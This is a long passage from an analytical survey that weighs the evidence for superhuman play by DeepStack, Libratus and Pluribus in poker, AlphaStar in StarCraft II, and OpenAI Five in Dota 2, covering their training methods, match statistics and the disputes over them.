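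Between 7 November and 12 December 2016, DeepStack played 33 people from 17 countries, recruited with help from the International Federation of Poker. Its actual chip winnings averaged 492 mbb/game, more than four standard errors above zero. Adjusting the results with AIVAT gave 486 mbb/game and cut the standard deviation by 85%, so the adjusted margin was more than 20 standard errors above zero.

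Luck can't explain this result, but the choice of opponents might explain some of its size. The players had described themselves as professionals when they registered, and only the top three won prizes, of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Only 11 of the 33 finished the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat those 11 by 394 mbb/game, so it must have won roughly 740 mbb/game from the other 22, about as much as if they had folded every hand. The 394 figure is a fairer measure of its edge over committed players. It beat ten of the 11 by a significant margin, but its lead of 70 mbb/game over the best of them could have been luck.

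### Libratus against four specialists

From 11 to 30 January 2017, four leading specialists in heads-up no-limit played 120,000 hands against Libratus for a prize pool of $200,000. Libratus won by 147 mbb/game and finished ahead of each of them. Because the opponents were stronger and the match was longer, this match is a better basis than DeepStack's study for dating machine victory in heads-up no-limit.

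Libratus's developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon, first computed a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified version, or abstraction, of the whole game. The blueprint distinguished every hand in the first two betting rounds, but it sorted the 55 million possible hands in the third round into 2.5 million groups and the 2.4 billion in the fourth into 1.25 million. Libratus followed the blueprint early in a hand. From the third round at the latest, it calculated a more detailed strategy during play that treated every hand separately.

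Earlier programs had also solved subgames during play, but they assumed that the opponent had been following the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm call this "unsafe" because an opponent can play differently. In their safer method, the calculation lets the opponent choose at the start of the subgame between taking the amount they could expect under the blueprint and playing on against the new strategy. For example, an opponent might expect to win 3 big blinds with aces and lose 1 with a pair of fours under the blueprint. If the new strategy would let fours lose only half a big blind, the opponent plays on with fours, and the algorithm has to adjust. Reusing the blueprint would give the opponent no gain from playing on, so the more detailed strategy shouldn't end up worse.

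Libratus relaxed the rule slightly, using estimates of these amounts instead of guaranteed upper limits, because strict versions had played too cautiously. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames. This guarantee doesn't show how exploitable the blueprint was in the early rounds.

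When an opponent bet an amount that the abstraction left out, Libratus solved the subgame again with the exact bet included. A separate part of the program used the opponents' actual bets to identify where the blueprint needed more detail, then computed the missing branches. Libratus therefore kept repairing its strategy during the match, while the specialists were looking for weaknesses in it.

### What changes with six players

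With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy can lose on average even when everyone else is also playing an equilibrium strategy. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. One equilibrium is for all three to choose at random, and another is for all three to choose heads. If one player follows the first and the other two follow the second, the player choosing at random will be the odd one out half the time and lose a dollar a round on average.

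Poker gives players less scope to coordinate than this, but a bad player's mistakes may still benefit one opponent at another's expense. There is also no known efficient method for finding an equilibrium in large games with three or more players, and CFR is not guaranteed to find one. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm therefore set the practical goal of building a program that consistently beats elite professionals. Only its results can show whether their program, Pluribus, met that goal.

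Pluribus also began with a blueprint, which it learned by playing against copies of itself, without human games. It used this strategy mostly in the first betting round and searched for a better one in later rounds. Libratus had always searched to the end of the hand, but the remaining game grows exponentially with the number of players. DeepStack's approach would have required solving huge numbers of training situations, which may not have been feasible for six players. Pluribus needed a way to stop its search early that required less computation.

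An ordinary depth limit on search doesn't work with hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a program moving first might search only as far as its own secret choice. If it assumes that the opponent will then play each move equally often, rock, paper and scissors all appear to be worth zero, so the program might play rock every time, which a real opponent would soon beat by switching to paper.

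Pluribus allowed for such switches. Where its search stopped, each remaining player could choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One was the blueprint, and the others were versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. To make the folding version, for instance, the researchers multiplied each probability of folding by five and rescaled the rest. A player who folded 20% of the time, called 50% and raised 30% would now fold about 56%, call 28% and raise 17%. The equivalent in rock-paper-scissors would be to let the opponent choose to always play rock, always play paper or always play scissors. Playing rock every time would then be worth −1, and only an equal mix of the three would avoid a loss.

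Before acting, Pluribus worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold, because if it bet only with its best hands, opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet. Brown and Sandholm call depth-limited search the most important improvement behind six-player play, and estimate that it probably cut the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

Pluribus gave up some safety by assuming that opponents had so far followed the strategy it had calculated for them, the kind of assumption Libratus had avoided. This "unsafe" search has no theoretical guarantee even with two players, but it was about four times faster and usually played better. To reduce the risk, Pluribus started each search at the beginning of the current betting round, which allowed for opponents who had already changed their strategy during that round.

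### The two Pluribus experiments

In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. The five came from a pool of 13, each of whom had won at least $1 million at poker. The players used fixed aliases, so they could study one another's habits, and they knew which player was the program.

Measured with AIVAT, Pluribus won 48 mbb/game with a standard error of 25, which puts its win rate about 1.9 standard errors above zero. If Pluribus had only been breaking even, it would have scored this well or better by luck about 2.8% of the time (one-sided p = 0.028), which is below the usual 5% threshold.

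Pluribus's result is only narrowly significant, however. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/game. DeepStack's researchers used a two-sided test, which counts surprising results in either direction. Under that test, Pluribus's p-value would be about 0.056, just above the 0.05 threshold. The one-sided test is defensible because Pluribus's researchers wanted to know only whether it was profitable, but the evidence is much weaker than for Libratus.

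The players also completed 13 extra hands, which the researchers left out. This was the more cautious choice, since including them would have raised the margin by 3 mbb/game, to 50.9. A change that large from 13 hands shows how sensitive the estimate is. With the extra hands included and the standard error still at 25, the p-value would fall to about 0.021. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, gives that figure in its announcement, probably because it included the extra hands.

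The other experiment put one person at a table with five copies of Pluribus. Chris Ferguson, who won the main event of the World Series of Poker in 2000, and Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles, played 5,000 hands each. The copies had no information about who their opponents were and didn't adapt to them, so they couldn't collude against the person. The researchers also replayed each hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted its result from the human's. This copy would break even on average against the other five, so subtracting its result removes luck much as a duplicate deal does.

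Elias and Ferguson lost an average of 32 mbb/game, with a standard error of 15 and a one-sided p-value of 0.014. Elias lost 40 mbb/game and Ferguson lost 25, although Ferguson's loss was not statistically significant on its own.

### How far Pluribus earned "superhuman"

Pluribus lost chips in the main experiment. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, report a raw result of −70 mbb/game with a standard error of 88, a loss of about 700 big blinds over the match. The claim that Pluribus won therefore depends entirely on AIVAT, a variance-reduction method that gives an estimate of +48 mbb/game. The gap of 118 mbb/game is about 1.3 raw standard errors, so bad luck could easily account for it.

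The same paper identifies a way to misuse AIVAT. Its results are unbiased only if researchers fix their estimates of each situation's value before they see the hands. Kim and Sandholm deliberately broke this rule with the published Pluribus hands. By adjusting the estimates afterwards, they could make every player at the table appear to have won or, with other estimates, to have lost. In a further test, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/game, which is impossible when one player's gain is another's loss.

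Kim and Sandholm stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct and that they know of no published study that broke the rule. But Sandholm co-wrote both papers, and outsiders can't fully repeat the original calculation. It requires the probabilities behind Pluribus's choices, and Brown and Sandholm withheld the code because people play poker for money. Without those probabilities, Kim and Sandholm's estimates ranged from −98 to −22 mbb/game, with standard errors of at least 75, which is too imprecise to contradict or confirm the original result.

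The opponents were strong players, including Ferguson, Elias and Greg Merson, who won the main event of the World Series of Poker in 2012. Their pay was modest for players of their standard, at $0.40 to $1.60 a hand depending on performance, or $72 to $288 an hour at 180 hands an hour. Nobody could lose money, so the players may have concentrated less than they would in a high-stakes game, although the researchers designed the payments to resemble normal incentives as closely as they could.

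Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at six-player no-limit cash games, played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus after the paper was finished. Facebook AI reports that he lost 5 mbb/game with a standard error of 10. His true average result could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 25 mbb/game to a win of about 15, so the match was effectively a draw. The combined results support calling Pluribus superhuman by Facebook AI's definition, which is that a program beats elite professionals in the long run. They don't show that it was superhuman in the stricter sense of being stronger than the best human player.

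It is also unclear how well Pluribus would have played against opponents with more time to study it. Its results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, and the professionals told Brown that they had found no weaknesses. In *Pluribus*, a 2019 forum discussion, the pseudonymous writer gwern reproduces a press report in which Elias recalled finding weaknesses in an earlier version, which bluffed too often. The researchers retrained it after he and others made suggestions, and Elias could find no weaknesses in the new version. Another forum member wrote that one of the professionals still thought it had some. That claim is second-hand, and nobody appears to have exploited such a weakness in the recorded matches.

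Ten thousand hands were too few to rule out large exploitable weaknesses in Pluribus. The abstraction-based heads-up programs had also seemed competent until local best response beat them by thousands of mbb/game. Pluribus was a different kind of program and may not have had weaknesses that large. With six players, there is no single worst-case opponent to test against, because the result also depends on how the other four play.

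### Later programs and language models

Later specialised programs continued to combine learning with search. In 2020 a team that included Brown presented ReBeL, which learned its estimates by playing against itself and searching before it acted, whereas DeepStack had learned from randomly generated situations. GTO Wizard's heads-up program beat Slumbot in 2022.

On the available evidence, general-purpose language models are not yet close to this level. The best result in the 2026 tests by Provost and colleagues was GPT-5.3's loss of about 160 mbb/game, more than three times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player. The four specialists lost to Libratus at a similar rate, 147 mbb/game, but they faced a different opponent, so the comparison doesn't show that the model plays as well as they did.

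## Evidence from the ranked ladder: AlphaStar in StarCraft II

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, achieved its best-documented result in 2019, when it played anonymously on the game's public ladder and reached Grandmaster, the top league. Most of its opponents did not know they were playing a machine, unlike the professionals who faced the poker programs. AlphaStar had already beaten two professionals in private matches in December 2018, but critics objected that it could act faster and see more of the map than a person.

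### What makes the game hard

A StarCraft II player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with its own units and buildings. The player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for more buildings, research and an army. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player sees only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to send scouts to find out what the opponent is building.

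Vinyals and colleagues, who built AlphaStar, count about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. The number is this large mainly because choices combine. A player with 50 units can give an order to any of 2⁵⁰ groups of them, or about 10¹⁵, and AlphaStar can aim an order at any point on a 256 by 256 grid. It also chooses the type of action and when to next observe the game. It makes thousands of these choices before it wins or loses, so trying actions at random would almost never produce a good plan.

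Earlier StarCraft programs relied heavily on hand-written rules. None had beaten a strong amateur, let alone a professional, even though some issued tens of thousands of commands a minute or viewed the whole map at once.

### Learning from human games

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate human players. It trained one neural network per race to predict a player's next action, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the ladder. Each network usually also received a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings the player made, which let a single network reproduce many styles of play. DeepMind then trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. In Protoss games, this raised the win rate against StarCraft II's built-in "elite" computer opponent from 87% to 96%. Imitation alone put AlphaStar above 84% of ranked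 human players.

The program then trained by reinforcement learning, receiving +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It also learned to predict the result from the current situation and became more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than predicted.

One of AlphaStar's learning rules, the upgoing policy update, prevents a later blunder from lowering the score of an earlier good move. Suppose the predicted result is +0.2 before an attack and +0.6 after it, but the program then blunders and loses, for a final result of −1. Scoring the attack by the final result would give it −1.2. The upgoing rule stops counting at the blunder and gives the attack +0.4. Adding this rule raised the average win rate against a fixed set of opponents from 73% to 82%.

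During training, the predictions also used what the opponent could see. Without that information, the average win rate in the same kind of test was only 22%. AlphaStar didn't need the predictions to play, so the extra information didn't show it hidden units in real games.

Programs trained by reinforcement learning tend to abandon strategies that take a long time to master. A program that is already good with ground units will lose more often when it first builds aircraft, because it uses them clumsily. It may then stop building them before it learns to use them well. To discourage this, DeepMind penalised the program when its action probabilities moved away from those of the network trained on human games, and the penalty grew with the difference. In some games it also gave the program a small extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game.

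### How self-play goes round in circles

Human data did not prevent self-play from cycling through the same strategies. DeepMind illustrates the problem with three Protoss units, Void Rays, Stalkers and Immortals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Stalkers beat Void Rays in 80% of games, Immortals beat Stalkers in 80%, and Void Rays beat Immortals in 80%. A program that has settled on Void Rays and trains only against its latest version will switch to Stalkers, then to Immortals, then back to Void Rays. Each version wins 80% of its games against the one before, so the program appears to improve steadily even though it has returned to its original strategy.

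The standard remedy of training against an even mixture of past versions, called fictitious self-play, gives rare opponents little weight. If nine of ten past versions build Void Rays and one builds Immortals, a program that always builds Stalkers wins

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

of its training games, and has little reason to correct its weakness against Immortals.

AlphaStar's method, prioritised fictitious self-play, gives more games to the opponents that are hardest to beat. In its main form,

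chance of meeting opponent B ∝ (1 − win rate against B)ᵖ,

where a larger p concentrates training on the most difficult opponents. With p = 2, each Void Ray version has a weight of 0.2² = 0.04 and the Immortal version has a weight of 0.8² = 0.64. Immortals then appear in 0.64 / (9 × 0.04 + 0.64) = 64% of games instead of 10%. The Stalker program now wins only about 42% of its training games, so it has to learn something else.

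### The league

This remedy works only if some program in the pool plays Immortals well. DeepMind therefore trained twelve programs together in what it called a league, nine of them to expose weaknesses.

The other three were the main agents, one for each race, which DeepMind meant to test against people. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against saved past players chosen by difficulty. The remaining 15% were against earlier opponents they could no longer beat and specialists that had previously defeated them.

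Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. When one beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached a time limit, the system saved a copy in the league and reset the exploiter to the network trained on human games. The exploiter then trained to find a new weakness. Six league exploiters searched for strategies that no player in the league could beat, even if those strategies had obvious weaknesses.

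Training lasted 44 days, used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for each program, and produced almost 900 saved players. In Protoss games alone, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so they had largely avoided such cycles, at least within their own league.

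### Which parts of the training mattered

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each part of AlphaStar contributed by training versions without that part, a procedure called ablation. They rated these versions on the Elo scale, on which a larger gap between two players means a more one-sided match. They set zero as the rating of a program that never acts. The game's own "very easy" opponent scored 418 and its "elite" opponent 603.

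| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategy summaries | 1,540 |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 |
| The same, with league exploiters as well | 1,824 |

Without human games, AlphaStar didn't reach the level of the "very easy" opponent. When it started from human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points over imitation alone. A penalty that kept it close to human play added another 380. Without that penalty, the program presumably lost much of the variety it had learned from people.

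These experiments were much smaller than the full training, using one map and only Protoss and stopping after 10¹⁰ steps. At the roughly 50,000 steps a second that Vinyals and colleagues report for the full system, that would take a little over two days, compared with 44 days for the full training. A program without human data might have improved with more time, so the figure of 149 shows how much human games sped up learning but doesn't establish that they were indispensable.

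Plain self-play did surprisingly well by Elo, scoring 1,519 compared with 1,540 for self-play combined with prioritised opponents. But its average worst win rate against its own past versions was 46%, compared with 71% for the combination. As in poker, an agent could do well on average and still have a weakness that only a particular opponent would expose.

### The first matches against professionals

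AlphaStar beat Dario Wünsch, known as TLO, 5–0 on 12 December 2018. A week later, after more training, it beat Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, by the same score. DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019, when MaNa beat a newer version in a live match.

In all these games both sides played Protoss, and the ten private games used a single map. TLO normally plays Zerg, so his defeat is less informative, although DeepMind also rated him a Grandmaster with Protoss. MaNa was a Protoss specialist. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, puts him at what appears to be 13th place in the 2018 World Championship Series Circuit, and cautions that beating him does not make AlphaStar the stronger player in general. An evenly matched opponent would win five games in a row only about 3% of the time, so the 5–0 score was probably not luck. A bigger problem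 than luck is that the two men faced eleven different versions in eleven games, so neither could use what he learned in one game against the same program in the next.

### The dispute over speed and map view

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute in these matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days after the announcement, it clarified that TLO's figure was so high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes been faster than either player's.

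Average actions per minute are not very informative because human players inflate them with actions that do nothing. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined what the players were doing at their fastest in the recorded games. In the second game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions a minute over five seconds, early on, while switching back and forth between his workers and a building. AlphaStar peaked at 495 in the middle of a battle, while directing individual units with perfect accuracy.

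Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between professionals. Their combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350 actions a minute, and one player won with a peak of only 215. AlphaStar's peak was close to or above 500 in every game it won against MaNa. These numbers are approximate because Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, judged by eye which moments counted as combat, but the gap is wide enough to support his view that speed substantially influenced the result. AlphaStar's precision added to its advantage. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* objected that superhuman control of single units undermines the idea that AlphaStar out-thought its opponents.

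AlphaStar also had a wider view. A person sees about one screen of the map in detail and has to move the camera to see more. The versions that won in December received a list of every unit on the map except enemy units that their own units couldn't see, so they could manage fights in several places without using actions to move the camera.

The version that lost to MaNa in January had to move a camera. DeepMind had rated it almost as strong as the others, at more than 7,000 on an internal leaderboard, but that rating came from games against other programs. MaNa won by repeatedly exploiting a basic failure in how the program managed its units. The camera may not have been the main reason for the loss, because this version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the ones that had beaten MaNa. In DeepMind's league, the programs chosen to play TLO, which had also trained for about a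 week, lost 94% of their games against those chosen to play MaNa. One live game can't separate the effect of the camera from the effect of shorter training, or show whether the December versions had the same flaw.

### The blind test

DeepMind tightened the rules before it put AlphaStar on the public ladder. All versions now used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. Each AlphaStar action could count as up to three on the game's own counter. AlphaStar also took about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act. It set the time of its next observation in advance, on average 370 milliseconds later, which could further delay its response to unexpected events.

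TLO advised on these limits and approved them, but he was also a co-author of the paper. Independent evidence broadly supports him. In ladder games that players believed they had played against AlphaStar, Korzekwa saw peaks of no more than 380 actions a minute, and these didn't occur during combat. Across the three races, Vinyals and colleagues recorded maximum rates of 571 to 823 effective actions a minute for AlphaStar and 873 to 4,166 for its human opponents. However, AlphaStar could select any group of units anywhere on the map, which people can't do as flexibly.

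In the small-scale experiments, halving the limit on actions reduced AlphaStar's Elo rating by 4 points, from 1,540 to 1,536. Removing the limit reduced the rating to 1,392, possibly because its training then went into fine control of units instead of varied strategies. This suggests that speed was not the source of the later version's strength. It doesn't settle the argument about the December matches, because these ratings come from games against other programs, which do not tire or misclick.

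The test took place on Battle.net, Blizzard's official online service, in the summer of 2019. Players on the European server could agree to be possible opponents, and most did. For each race, DeepMind tested AlphaStar for 30 games after imitation alone, 60 games after 27 days in the league and 30 games after the full 44 days, for a total of 360 games across the three races. Blizzard's system chose the opponents. AlphaStar played on only four of the seven maps then in use, because Blizzard had changed the selection after training.

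After 50 games of the middle stage, players noticed three accounts that had all played exactly the same number of games. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, recordings from those accounts also showed actions that would be extremely difficult for a human. DeepMind spread the final games over several accounts to restore anonymity. It then calculated each rating from the results with Blizzard's model,

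chance of winning ≈ Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) / 568),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two equal players each have a 50% chance, and a lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's chance to about 64%.

The table gives the final results. The last column applies Blizzard's model to a match between each version and TLO, whose rating over his latest 200 games was 6,334.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Ranked players below it | Wins in 30 games | Predicted win rate against TLO |
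|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 99.93% | 25 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 99.86% | 18 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 99.76% | 18 | 19% |

Thirty games is a small sample for estimating a rating. Over 30 evenly matched games, the win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which corresponds to roughly 130 rating points under this model. Blizzard and professional players had advised DeepMind that 60 games would bring the uncertainty below 50 points, which looks optimistic. The percentile is more certain than the rating because so few people play at this level. Even a rating of 5,531, about 300 points below the Zerg result, would have placed AlphaStar above 99.5% of ranked players.

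### What Grandmaster rank establishes

About 90,000 people had a rank on the European server, so the percentiles imply that around 60 players were at or above the level of the Protoss version, 130 at or above the Terran version and 220 at or above the Zerg version. Grandmaster league holds the top 200 players in a region, so the Zerg version was near its cutoff. These are excellent results, but players near the top of the ladder differ greatly in strength. According to the model, TLO, who was not among the favourites for a world title, would be favoured against all three versions.

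On the ladder, AlphaStar faced people who played all three races in many styles but had no reason to play unusually. DeepMind also checked its robustness against programs trained to follow 17 particular strategies, such as an early attack with aircraft, and AlphaStar beat a growing share of them as training went on. But neither test let a determined opponent play the same version repeatedly, a gap that Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge.

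Some evidence suggests that AlphaStar would have struggled against such an opponent. Korzekwa describes recorded games in which a suspected AlphaStar account trapped its units inside its own base with its own buildings, or crowded them into a dangerous bottleneck. It also sometimes stuck to a failing plan. A strong human player would rarely make these mistakes, and an opponent who saw them regularly could plan around them. In a comment published by DeepMind, MaNa praised the new version but said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

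Researchers disagreed about what the result meant. Scientific American reports that DeepMind considered the StarCraft II challenge complete. Jon Dodge of Oregon State University called the program "essentially superhuman". Dave Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland thought it was the strongest StarCraft program so far, but vulnerable to strategies it had not seen and "not yet even close" to a world champion. The ratings support Churchill's view. AlphaStar played at a human level, matching very strong players under much fairer conditions than in December, but some people were still clearly better.

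### Later matches and systems

No published match up to October 2026 appears to show the world's best player losing to a program under fair conditions. The nearest case is a set of games at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, in November 2019. In a forum thread started by franzji (2019), one poster cited messages from TLO as evidence that AlphaStar had beaten Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, 4–1. Another poster wrote that Serral couldn't use his own equipment or set up his usual keyboard shortcuts, a serious handicap in a game that depends on hundreds of practised commands a minute. The posters also disagreed about which races were played. Serral was a much stronger opponent than MaNa or TLO, but the games are weak evidence because DeepMind and Blizzard do not seem to have published a formal account.

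Later research built on AlphaStar's methods but did not settle whether machines or people were stronger. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a league-trained program that focused on Zerg. Its developers could not place it on the official ladder without Blizzard's permission, so they arranged games against people ranked Master or Grandmaster and asked those players to assess it. Its level is therefore less certain than AlphaStar's. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the league's three types of program greatly increase the computation needed, and lists three studies from 2020 to 2024 that refined league training.

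*Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023) describes a more recent and much cheaper approach that uses language models. Researchers adapted openly available models in about 70 hours on two graphics processors, and the project used a tiny fraction of AlphaStar's computing power. Thirty Master and Grandmaster players, some of them professionals, took part in the experiments for $15 each, but the project did not include the equivalent of a title match.

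AlphaStar has therefore remained the standard reference, though later accounts have overstated its record. It beat TLO and MaNa in private test matches, on one map, before DeepMind imposed the stricter limits, but *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) credits it with defeating professionals in StarCraft II tournaments.

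## Evidence from exhibition and public games: OpenAI Five in Dota 2

Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five beat reigning world champions in a public match with a full published record. OpenAI's program defeated the Dota 2 team OG by two games to none on 13 April 2019. Five days later OpenAI opened it to the public, and it won more than 99% of about 7,000 games. All these games used a reduced version of Dota 2, so the main uncertainty is how far the results apply to the full game.

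### A long game on a hidden map

The two teams of five have their bases in opposite corners of a square map, and each player controls a hero with its own spells. Streams of weak computer-controlled units called creeps march towards each base and fight any enemies they meet. Players earn gold by killing creeps and enemy heroes, and spend it on items that strengthen their own heroes. As in StarCraft II, each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings.

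OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second for about 45 minutes, so it makes about 20,000 decisions per hero. Berner and colleagues count between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions at each step, depending on the hero, compared with about 35 in chess and 250 in Go. Many of these actions differ only slightly. In the games against OG, a hero had an average of about eight basic commands to choose from, such as moving or casting a spell. The number of actions is much larger because some commands can combine with any of up to 189 targets and 81 nearby positions.

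The long delay between a decision and its result is probably a greater difficulty. A poor choice in the fifth minute may contribute to a defeat 40 minutes later, after thousands of other choices. Valve, the game's publisher, also changed the rules about every two weeks in 2018, according to OpenAI (2018).

### How the program learned

OpenAI Five is a neural network with about 159 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. Five copies of the network each control one hero, and an extra input identifies which one. Most of the parameters are in a component that carries information from one step to the next, which helps the program keep track of things that are no longer visible.

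OpenAI trained the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Like AlphaStar, the network learns to predict its future rewards and becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than predicted. "Proximal" refers to a limit on how much each update changes the network's behavior. Suppose the network attacks with 10% probability in some situation, and the attack turns out well. Under OpenAI's setting of 20%, PPO stops rewarding increases in that probability above 12% when training on the same batch of games. Without such a limit, a few lucky games could disrupt a strategy that usually works.

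If OpenAI Five were rewarded only for winning, it would receive a reward once in 20,000 decisions. OpenAI therefore added smaller rewards and penalties for events that players generally consider good or bad, a technique called reward shaping. A win was worth 5 points to every hero on the team, and destroying an outer tower was worth 2.25. A hero who died lost 1 point. The program subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's own so that both teams could not gain from the same events.

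Individual rewards can make teammates compete for the same gold. OpenAI controlled this with a number called team spirit, written τ:

hero's final reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average.

If one hero earns 1 point and the other four earn nothing, the team average is 0.2. With τ = 0.3, the successful hero receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI started with a low τ, which made it easier to tell which of each hero's own actions had worked, and raised τ to 1 as training went on. It also lengthened the period over which the program weighed future rewards, from one minute to fourteen.

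Reward shaping gave the program some human knowledge, even though the program did not imitate human games. In a small experiment, a version rewarded only according to whether it won or lost learned to beat OpenAI's hand-written program consistently, but it needed far more games. The experiment was too short to show whether that version could have reached a professional level.

The program played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones, favouring the older versions it still had trouble beating. This is a simpler safeguard against forgetting than AlphaStar's league, which trained separate programs to find weaknesses. OpenAI also varied the conditions of the training games. Roshan, a powerful creature in a fixed place on the map, could easily kill the heroes early in training, so the program would have learned to avoid him permanently. OpenAI randomised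 Roshan's health so that he was sometimes easy to kill and the program could discover the reward for killing him.

Training ran for ten months, during which both Dota 2 and the program changed repeatedly. To avoid restarting training after each change, the team used techniques it called surgery. For example, when engineers added a new input to the network, they set its initial influence on every decision to zero. The network therefore played exactly as before, and further training increased the input's influence if the input proved useful. OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries, including one that moved the program to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before it played OG.

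### From one hero to five

OpenAI's first public success was in a one-against-one version of the game. On 11 August 2017, its program beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, 2–0 on the main stage of The International, the annual world championship. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) reported that the program also went undefeated that week against several top professionals, including SumaiL, whom the company considered the world's best one-against-one player.

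SumaiL called the program unbeatable after losing 6–0, but other players at the event soon beat it. OpenAI let them try anything over more than 1,000 games, and its *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three methods that worked. In one, a player lured dozens of the program's creeps into a long chase around the map, and its undefended tower eventually fell. A few games against the best player in the world had not revealed this weakness because he was trying to win in the normal way.

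Machine victory in the five-against-five game still looked very distant. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, wrote that current methods could not solve it and that researchers needed new ideas. Less than a year later, OpenAI Five was beating amateur teams, and OpenAI announced that it would try to beat top professionals at The International in August 2018. The table lists OpenAI Five's main matches from August 2018 onwards, recorded by Berner and colleagues, with the program's score first.

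| Date | Opponents | Score | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Public |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Private |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese professionals | 0–2 | Public |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Private |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | Private |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Private |
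| 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Public |

The program's one loss on 5 August shows how much the choice of heroes matters. For the third game, the audience deliberately picked a bad combination of five heroes for the program. OpenAI (2018) reports that the program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before play began, and it lost in 36 minutes.

Until mid-August, the rules had also suited the program unusually well. In normal Dota 2 at the time, each team had one courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes and can be killed. OpenAI had given every hero a courier that could not die. These couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, which let the program's heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat.

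OpenAI Five had trained with a single courier for only about six days when it lost both games at The International. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) said that the program needed more training and fewer bugs, and did not blame the courier change for the losses. On 18 August, the team also removed what it called "cheating" observations from the program's input, according to its log of changes. The win over the commentators came before both changes, so it is weaker evidence than the later matches.

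The program did not lose another game in the published list. OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement to eight times as much training computation, and reports that the April version beat the August version in 99.9% of games. These test games used the latest rules, which the August version had never trained on, so the figure somewhat exaggerates the difference.

### The match against OG

According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*, OG chose an unorthodox line-up in the first game because it expected the program to handle early ambushes and unpredictable play badly. OG lost that game in 38 minutes and the second in 21.

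The program may have gained an advantage before the first game started. Seventeen heroes allow 4,900,896 pairings of two five-hero teams, and OpenAI had estimated the program's chance of winning with each one. On the program's turns to choose, a search found the hero that left it with the best chance if OG made the strongest replies. OG's first choice raised the program's estimated chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%, and OG's next two choices raised it further. The estimates are based on how OpenAI Five would play each line-up against itself, so they may be wrong for heroes that people use differently. Still, they suggest that OG was at a disadvantage in choosing from a small pool of heroes that the program had practised with for months.

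A 2–0 score alone is weak statistical evidence. The longer record is much more convincing. From October 2018 to April 2019, OpenAI Five won twelve games in a row against four professional teams. If every game had been an even contest, this would have happened only once in 4,096 attempts. Treating the games as equivalent, the lowest win rate compatible with twelve straight wins at 95% confidence is

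0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%.

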